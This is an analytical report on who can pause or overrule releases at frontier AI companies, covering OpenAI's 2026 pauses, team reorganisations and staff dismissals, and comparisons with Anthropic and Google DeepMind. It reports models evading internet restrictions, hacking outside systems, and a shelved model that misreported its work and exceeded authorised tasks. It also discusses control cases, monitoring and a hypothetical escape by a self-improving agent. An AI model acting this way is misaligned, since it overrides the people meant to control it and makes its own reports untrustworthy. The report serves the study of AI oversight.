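### Who tests, advises, decides and can overrule

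The Preparedness Framework sets out how a test result should become a decision at OpenAI.

1. Evaluators test the model and compile a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which explains how harm could occur, how well the protections work and what risk remains.
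4. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Suppose a model reaches High for biology, and the advisory group thinks the model's filters are too easy to defeat. The group can recommend a delay, but the chief executive can release the model anyway. Management can even decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. Management also appoints the group's chair and members, and members serve one-year terms.

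The power to overrule management lies with the committee Kolter chairs, which is part of the board of OpenAI's foundation. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they secured terms that let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release. On paper, this gives the committee a veto, and its duty is to OpenAI's mission rather than to the company's shareholders.

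Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can use this power well. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Such a committee depends on management to tell it what is going wrong. The campaign could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that preceded that summer's breach of Hugging Face.

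OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each of three stages, as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to the public. OpenAI writes that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and that the committee may oversee them, so the wording leaves unclear which decisions either body actually sees.

Anthropic's policy introduced a Responsible Scaling Officer, and under the 2024 version this officer and the chief executive jointly made the final decision about thresholds and safeguards. A safety official who shares the decision has a stronger position than an advisory group that management can ignore, as long as the official is willing to disagree with the chief executive.

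Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the company's board. In April 2026 Anthropic allowed the trust to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports, gave it the power to approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. These changes help the trust find out about a danger but do not themselves allow it to block a release, so they give it less power than OpenAI's committee has on paper.

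### Whether anyone has used the power

The best evidence that a safety department has real power would be a case where it wanted to stop, the chief executive wanted to continue, and the company stopped. No frontier company has published such a case. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. But Kolter said there had been no pushback, so the requests do not show what would happen if management resisted.

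Decisions not to stop are also informative. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own evaluations on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The breach of Hugging Face came later. More formal power would not have helped in that case, because the staff who might have recommended a stop saw no need for one.

Four larger decisions followed between August and November.

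| Decision | What stopped | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the former; the largest run restarted on 28 August | OpenAI has named nobody |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI has named nobody |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Beyond the planned October launch | OpenAI has named nobody; its head of safety systems explained the decision |
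| Anthropic, November | Large-scale training of its next model | At least six weeks | The chief executive announced it |

#### The August pause

On 6 August OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause in any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August the company disclosed a wider slowdown, which Fortune described as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

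The pause was narrower than the Preparedness Framework's rule, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let work on Astra continue wherever it met the new requirements. The company can reasonably argue that the rule did not fully apply, because it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, or that the new requirements were the safeguards the rule calls for. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it had not done so. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising its protections when it needed them.

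Some evidence suggests that safety staff influenced the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that test results prompted it, and that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Under the framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive had named would have made the final decision.

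OpenAI was also under strong outside pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but its 18 August post names the breach as one of two developments that made the work more urgent, so the breach almost certainly mattered. A government order probably played no part, since a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

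#### The September pause

The September pause covered more work and had a clearer trigger. On 20 September a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI's "safety case" for the training, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. When that proved false, OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also decided not to resume training that model.

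This is probably the best public evidence that OpenAI's safety procedures can stop work. The company's monitoring caught the problem, and the reason for stopping came from the company's own written argument. The Hugging Face breach and public scrutiny may have made managers more willing to stop. OpenAI has not said who ordered the wider pause.

The incident also showed that authority to stop a run needs to come with a quick way to do it. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was about five times the 30-minute limit OpenAI had set a month earlier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output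 within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on rules to make these documents standard. If it adopts them, a safety team that finds a flaw in the safety argument will have a specific reason to delay training.

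#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

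NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers had flagged the behaviour before OpenAI abandoned the launch. Together with Jain's public explanation, this suggests the safety department's findings were decisive, even if an executive made the final decision. Outside pressure may also have contributed to the decision, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny over its agents' behaviour.

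OpenAI gave up a planned launch, so the decision is stronger evidence than a promise or a new committee. It is weaker evidence about existential risk, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the model. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a decision about a model that customers would love and only the safety researchers distrusted.

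A reader of the Preparedness Framework could not have predicted the decision from its thresholds, because the three abilities it tracks do not include deception or overstepping instructions. The framework mentions these behaviors mainly as signs that a safeguard might fail. OpenAI evidently applies other standards to its releases, some of which may be stricter than the published ones.

#### Anthropic's delay

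Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. According to the Greek site InfoCom (2026), the company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

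If TraeAI is right that the 2026 policy contains no pause commitment, Anthropic's rules did not require the delay. The company's leaders seem to have chosen it, and nobody has reported whether the safety department asked for it. Amodei also presented proposals that day for laws on the pace of AI development, and a company that has slowed down voluntarily can argue for such laws more convincingly. Anthropic may have delayed both for safety and to support those proposals.

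## How to read the closing of a safety team, from OpenAI's record

OpenAI's first safety pause, in August 2026, came a month after it put its safety teams under a new leader. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had already closed three other teams whose names suggested work on advanced AI. A company that closes a team may be ending the work or moving the same people to places where they have more influence. Four questions help to tell the difference.

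1. Task: what did the team do, and how much of it concerned catastrophe?
2. People: did its members leave the company, and do those who stayed still do the same work?
3. Overview: who now puts the separate findings together and judges the danger as a whole?
4. Reporting line: who manages the people doing the work, and what else is that manager responsible for?

OpenAI is the best company to practise on, since reporters have followed its reorganisations closely and many former employees have spoken publicly.

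### Superalignment (July 2023 to May 2024)

The Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its 2023 computing power, studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the team's first results, from December 2023, described a method that might let people supervise such systems. Hardly any other team worked so directly on existential risk.

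The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Goldman that some members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But he estimated that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety, in this team and others, and that only about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo was already a critic of OpenAI, but his estimate is plausible because Goldman names ten people who had left and the company's reply gave no other figures.

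No single group seems to have taken over the question the team worked on. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee the same month, but a committee that reviews decisions can't replace researchers who spend years on one problem. By April 2025, only two of the five senior technical staff among the committee's original members still had similar jobs at OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

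The researchers who stayed had also lost influence with senior management. Sutskever was a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, so he could raise the team's concerns there himself. John Schulman, another co-founder, led work on alignment but left for Anthropic in August. This closing looks like a real loss on all four questions.

### AGI Readiness (closed October 2024)

The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared to develop and govern increasingly capable AI. This was policy work, so closing the team did not directly reduce alignment research. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned as it closed, partly because of limits on what he could publish. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI.

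OpenAI moved the team's economists to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and split the rest among other teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Some projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment, as Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported. At least one member, who worked on policy for dangerous-capability tests, later resigned after seeing no place at OpenAI to continue their work.

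The economists' move is easy to defend, because research on how AI affects jobs fits well under a chief economist. The loss of a team with an overview is harder to make up for. Judging whether a company is ready for AGI means comparing its security, alignment research and policies with one another and with the state of the law. If each member of the team takes one of these subjects to a different department, the company may keep all the expertise but have nobody responsible for judging whether it is ready.

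### Mission Alignment (September 2024 to February 2026)

The name of OpenAI's mission alignment team misled people, because it suggested technical research on alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news, described a group of seven that promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) originally said the team had worked on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", a description that came from OpenAI. The website Ftrain quotes TechCrunch's revised wording, which describes a team that communicated the company's mission to its employees and the public.

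OpenAI called the Mission Alignment team a "support function", according to The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*. If that is accurate, closing the team ended little or no technical safety research, and Gizmodo was wrong to suggest that the team succeeded Superalignment. OpenAI had an interest in making the team sound unimportant after closing it, but the team's small staff and Platformer's account support the description.

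The projects that came from AGI Readiness are some reason to take the closing seriously. Any that were still running in February 2026 had to move for the second time in sixteen months. OpenAI said the work would continue throughout the organisation, but Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale* noted that the company had not named the departments the six or seven employees would join. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether anyone continued the projects.

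The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", studying how the world would change in response to AI. He resigned in July after nearly nine years at the company. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), Achiam had been considering the move for some time and thought it was possible to work on AI safety from outside a frontier company. It is therefore worth checking whether a team's leader is still in a reported new post after six months.

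### The merger of safety and research (July 2026)

In July 2026 OpenAI changed who managed its safety teams but did not announce that it was closing any of them. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

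Heidecke's responsibilities had included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, so the merger affected work on catastrophic risk. Chen presented it as a response to growing coordination problems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A good argument for the merger is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can change the training early, when a problem is easy to fix. A separate department may see the model only when it is nearly finished and the company has already planned a launch.

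The drawback is a conflict of interest. Suppose that two weeks before a model's release, tests show that it deceives users. An independent head of safety can take a dispute over the release to the chief executive. A vice-president responsible for both research progress and safety may settle the matter without anyone more senior hearing of a disagreement. This is less worrying in Glaese's case because she had led alignment at OpenAI, and the Safety Advisory Group can still send its recommendations to the chief executive. But the conflict comes with the job, and the next person to hold it may have a different background.

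The timing was also poor. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as those models were found to have hacked outside systems. No public evidence links the reorganisation to the hacking, but people who have just changed managers may take longer to work out who should act on a warning.

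#### Which departures matter

Several other people with safety or ethics responsibilities left that summer. They included Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company less than a year. Agarwal's exit may matter more for catastrophic risk, because she was chairing the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025. Terms in the group last one year, though, so she may have given up that role before she left.

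Senior people were also leaving other parts of the company. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced their departures in August. Fidji Simo, Sam Altman's deputy, had stepped back in July because of ill health. A source told Axios that the departures were an overdue removal of weak leaders. That may be true of some commercial managers, but it does not explain why a particular safety leader left. A long list of departing executives is poor evidence about safety unless it identifies who did safety work and why they left.

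### Preparedness: closed or reorganised?

OpenAI formed the Preparedness team in late 2023. The team tested whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed protections against it, so its work was close to the centre of OpenAI's published safety framework.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, in what the company called "streamlining" ahead of its planned stock market listing. Other articles repeated the story, including *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI then denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which had originally relied on the Financial Times alone. ETV Bharat received the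 same statement for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's article was updated on 18 August.

| Point | Financial Times | OpenAI | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the work continue? | Yes, in existing teams | Yes | No |
| Who is responsible for each danger? | Senior staff, with separate owners for areas such as biology and cybersecurity | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | No |
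| Whom do they report to? | No name in the accounts of its report | Saachi Jain | No |

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian summary of the Financial Times report, adds that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, was staying at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself. If he is the leader for self-improvement whom the spokesperson mentioned, he went from overseeing all the catastrophic risks to overseeing one of them. OpenAI could call this a restructuring of the team, and a critic could call it the end of the team.

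A similar disagreement could have arisen a year earlier. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams, which dealt with capabilities, evaluations and protections. The 2026 arrangement divides the work by subject instead of by function. This lets one person follow biological risk from the first test to the final safeguard, but it makes dangers that combine several subjects easier to miss. An agent might be fairly good at both hacking and AI research without reaching the threshold for either, yet the two abilities together could help it escape from a test and then improve itself.

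Somebody therefore has to judge the combination, and that may be Jain, as the common manager, or the Safety Advisory Group. Constantin's claim that "no single team now holds the whole picture" could still be right, since neither is a team that studies the question full time. The 2025 framework did not name the group's members, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well they could do this job.

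The post of head of preparedness has also been unstable. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from the post to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, then left the role in early 2025 to write code for healthcare projects. Scandinaro joined from Anthropic nearly a year later, in February 2026. If the Financial Times is right about his new role, none of the three held the post for a full year. That is a problem on either account of what happened in July, because a new head needs time to learn how the tests work and to build enough standing to oppose a launch.

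### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the accusation included giving confidential material to an outside safety organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In July, OpenAI had given researchers from METR and Redwood Research six days in its offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which Korbak said the company had blamed his firing on how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired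 for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, which is one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers also said in a letter that they were not the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

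OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the three researchers that the whole industry needs to ensure its models can still be monitored.

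Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not described the additional breach, and the researchers cannot prove what their managers were thinking. Someone who criticises a company may also break its rules, so the criticism doesn't show that the accusation was a pretext. But the dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. A safety researcher who has to talk to METR needs to know which facts are confidential, and cannot learn that from three dismissals without a published explanation. Wang similarly wrote that people close to the risks would now be afraid to speak.

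The one precedent was in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it, over alleged leaks. Five dismissals in two and a half years do not show that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly than others. Showing that would require knowing how many employees it has dismissed for leaks in total and what share of them worked on safety.

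Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other outside assessors, and METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms restrict assessors more than some people had hoped. Altman had pledged in September to give assessors the same access as employees, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the agreements fall short of this. For example, Apollo Research's assessors may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

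### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left at about the same time for a different reason, after more than three years at the company. Robinson explained the decision in an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes Robinson as calling former colleagues smart and hard-working, but writing that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

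Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI learns by trial and error, fixing problems after release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thinks this approach guarantees failures and that the industry should learn from nuclear power and aviation, where no single human error or broken machine should be able to cause a disaster. The essay cites the breach of Hugging Face and the failure of an automatic system to stop a rogue agent.

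The comparison has limits because nuclear engineers know in detail how a reactor can fail, partly from past accidents, while AI developers cannot list all the ways a new model might misbehave. Trial and error works well for finding these when mistakes are small, but an irreversible loss of control would leave no chance to apply the lesson. The argument for several independent safeguards therefore does not depend on knowing exactly how a model will fail.

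OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Those measures address some of what Robinson asked for, but not the pace of launches, which he blamed for the lack of care.

Robinson's criticism is also a reason not to pay too much attention to organisation charts, since a company could keep every safety team intact and still give them too little time. He said it would have been right to stay and fight for a change of approach, but that the company moved too fast for this to be realistic. As a former insider, he is a good witness to how the work felt, though one person's account cannot show how common the feeling was.

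### Weakened, or spread through the company?

The case that OpenAI repeatedly weakened its safety work is strongest for 2024, because of the departures that Kokotajlo described and the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". According to Tech Brew's summary, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 argued that the company had systematically abandoned its original commitment to safety as it grew. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture of putting growth ahead of safety and citing 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Former employees may have grievances and a lawsuit presents only one side, but these accounts are consistent with the departures and the missing computing power, which are harder to dismiss.

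Later evidence better fits the view that safety work spread through the company. By May 2026 about 200 people worked on safety there, and nobody appears to have lost a job when the Preparedness work moved. Within three months of the merger, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model after safety tests. That would be unexpected if the merger had silenced the safety staff, but outside pressure may explain the decisions better than the new structure does.

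Both views can be right if they are about different kinds of work. Suppose a safety department grows from 60 people to 200, while its group on controlling superhuman AI shrinks from 30 to 16. The company can truthfully say that its safety staff has more than tripled, even if a critic is right that it has nearly halved the research that matters most for existential risk. Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. Its research on controlling far more capable systems shrank in 2024, and there is no public evidence that it has fully recovered. Testing, safeguards and monitoring for current models seem to have grown. People worried mainly about superintelligence therefore have more reason to be concerned about the record than those worried mainly about misuse.

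More specific evidence could settle what remains in doubt.

| Evidence | Sign of weakening | Sign of spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred staff, a year later | Most have left or work on products | Most still do safety work |
| People and computing power for long-term alignment research | A shrinking share of all research | A steady or growing share |
| Objections from safety staff | Managers usually overrule them | They delay launches even when the public isn't watching |
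| Time for testing before a release | Falls as models become more capable | Keeps up with the models |
| Judgement of the combined risk | Nobody is clearly responsible | A named person or group signs it |

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing its models from months to days. The company objected that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair. OpenAI could show who was right by publishing how many days each model was tested and what the testers did in that time.

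Outsiders can follow some of the transferred staff through professional profiles and the author lists of papers, but they cannot see the objections that managers overruled. The assessors who arrived in November may not uncover those objections either, because their agreements cover model behaviour and the quality of monitoring, not how internal disputes were decided.

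## How to compare the safety departments of other AI companies

Most AI companies get much less press coverage than OpenAI, so it is easy to mistake a company that says little about its safety staff for one that has none. Asking the same questions about every company and recording which answers are missing makes this mistake less likely.

1. Team: does the company have a named team for catastrophic or existential risk, as opposed to everyday product safety?
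2. Leader: who runs it?
3. Reporting line: who is above the leader, and who decides whether a model is safe enough to release?
4. Publications: what has the company published about extreme risks?
5. Purpose: has a founder or executive said what the team is for?

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute is a good place to start, because the institute asked nine companies about their safety teams and published the replies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the Chinese company also known as Zhipu) answered the survey. In the table, "none found" means that the institute looked and found nothing, and "not given" means that its report has no answer, though one may exist elsewhere.

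| Company | Team | Leader | Who approves a release | Papers on extreme risks | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards | Evan Hubinger (alignment science); others not given | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | 46 | Follows from its "origin as a safety research lab" |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety and alignment | Not given | An unnamed "governance function" | 40 | Preventing severe harm from AGI |
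| Meta | Preparedness, red-teaming and alignment; AI security | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer | 9 | Not given for the team |
| xAI | None found | Not given | Not given | None found | Not given |
| Alibaba Cloud | A model-level team and a security team | Not given | Not given | 4 | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | Not given | Not given | None found | Immediate product safety |
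| DeepSeek | Not given | Not given | Not given | None found | Not given |
| Mistral | Not given | Not given | Not given | None found | Not given |

A blank should not count as a "no". The institute's report contains no reply from Google DeepMind to the question about safety teams, but it lists 40 of the company's safety papers and summarises its safety team's research plan.

The paper counts cover 2023 to May 2026. They build on a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, and include work that might plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. The list covers a narrower subject than the 2026 conference count, but it also includes work published outside conferences. Including that work helps Anthropic, which publishes much of its work on its own sites and had fewer conference papers than Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

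### Anthropic

Anthropic's four named groups cover most of the functions of a safety department. The frontier red team, for example, looks for dangerous abilities. The survey also asked how many technical staff each team has, but Anthropic did not answer.

Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team, also manages alignment researchers at Anthropic. It is not clear how his job fits with Hubinger's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic and reports to Leike. She had spent the previous year working on how models should respond to users who show emotional dependency or signs of mental illness. If she continues that work, her hire will have enlarged the alignment team without adding anyone who works on existential risk.

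Mint reported that Anthropic also says safety is "not siloed into one function". A company can work this way and still have specialised teams, but each group may assume that another is checking. Anthropic reduces this risk by making one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out its safety policy.

Anthropic also intends to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles. If this works, a small team could oversee safety work throughout a large company. But Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that capable models might deceive people or hide evidence, so the safety department would rely partly on the kind of system it is supposed to check.

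Anthropic has said more than most companies about what its safety research is for. Its 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety" describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic futures, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. In 2025 Dario Amodei set a more specific goal of having interpretability tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". The deadline is clear, but "most" is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a model has.

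*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply to Jacob Coxon in which Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. His assessment is more useful than any organisation chart. He had little to gain by understating his own field's progress, so it is good evidence that a well-staffed safety department can still lack a solution.

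#### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February 2026. Some headlines, such as NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026), made him sound like the head of the whole safety department, although he ran one of several teams.

The team was about a year old. According to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*, it studied misuse, misalignment, ways to prevent catastrophes, and how relying on chatbots might disempower the people who use them. In his resignation letter, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, Sharma lists his main achievements at the company: studying why models flatter their users, developing and deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and writing one of the first safety cases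 for an AI system. His departure mattered because much of this work concerned catastrophic risk.

Sharma's reasons are harder to interpret. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic, where people faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". But he gave no example, and also said he had achieved what he wanted to there. He planned to write, and perhaps to take a degree in poetry. Nothing in the letter supports online commentators' guess that Anthropic had rushed out Claude Opus 4.6, released a few days earlier.

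Leike's complaint when he left OpenAI was much more specific. He said his team had been short of computing power, which other people could confirm. Sharma's letter is some evidence of commercial pressure at Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that the company cut or overruled his team. Ethan Perez, another safety leader there, praised Sharma's work as critical to making models safer. It would be more informative to know who replaced Sharma and whether the team kept its staff and computing power.

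Other resignations are easily mistaken for losses of safety staff. NDTV lists Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur with Sharma among people who had left Anthropic's safety side, but it describes one as working in research and development and the other as an AI scientist, and both said they were leaving to start something new. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) correctly links Coxon's resignation to safety concerns, but he was not on the safety staff either.

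Stanciuc explains that Coxon criticized the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI as inadequate given the pressure on the companies, not as fake. In Coxon's account, their researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Hiring more safety researchers would not remove that pressure.

### Google DeepMind

In a 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team gave an unusually full account of what it thinks could go wrong. The paper is about severe, civilisation-scale harm from AI that performs at roughly the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. It identifies four sources of harm and concentrates on two of them, misuse and misalignment. It gives less attention to mistakes and to structural risks, in which harm comes from many people and systems interacting and no single one is to blame.

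For misalignment, the team proposes two lines of defence. The first is to train the model so that it has the right aims. The second is to assume that this may have failed, and to secure the surrounding system so that a misaligned model cannot do serious damage. Before using a model, the company would make a safety case in one of two ways:

- An inability case argues that the model isn't capable of causing the harm.
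- A control case argues that the company would catch the model if it tried.

As models improve, it will become harder to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm. A company can show fairly easily that a weak model cannot hack a bank, but for a very capable model it would have to show that its monitors would notice the attempt. The safety team's plan therefore depends increasingly on monitors that are hard for the model to fool.

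Google DeepMind's choice of problems also leaves a gap. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is mostly a structural risk. Even if the team succeeded at everything it is trying to do, people could still hand control to AI systems that worked exactly as intended. A technical team can reasonably leave this risk to others, but somebody else then has to work on it.

A team can also change direction without changing its name. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they were moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now prefer "pragmatic interpretability", which uses partial knowledge of a model to do something useful, such as uncovering a secret goal or suppressing the model's awareness that it is in a test. They measure progress by how well they do on such tasks. Amodei's aim of detecting most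 problems by 2027 is more ambitious, so interpretability teams at different companies may define success quite differently.

It is much less clear who at Google DeepMind can act on the team's findings. An earlier version of the company's safety framework listed an AGI Safety Council among the bodies that might approve its plans, but the April 2026 version refers only to the "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Google DeepMind is also part of an ordinary for-profit company, with no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI foundation's committee.

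The institute's report does not name the safety team's leaders, but that doesn't mean the company hides them. Researchers put their names on their papers, so the senior authors on the team's recent papers are the obvious people to look up.

### Meta and xAI

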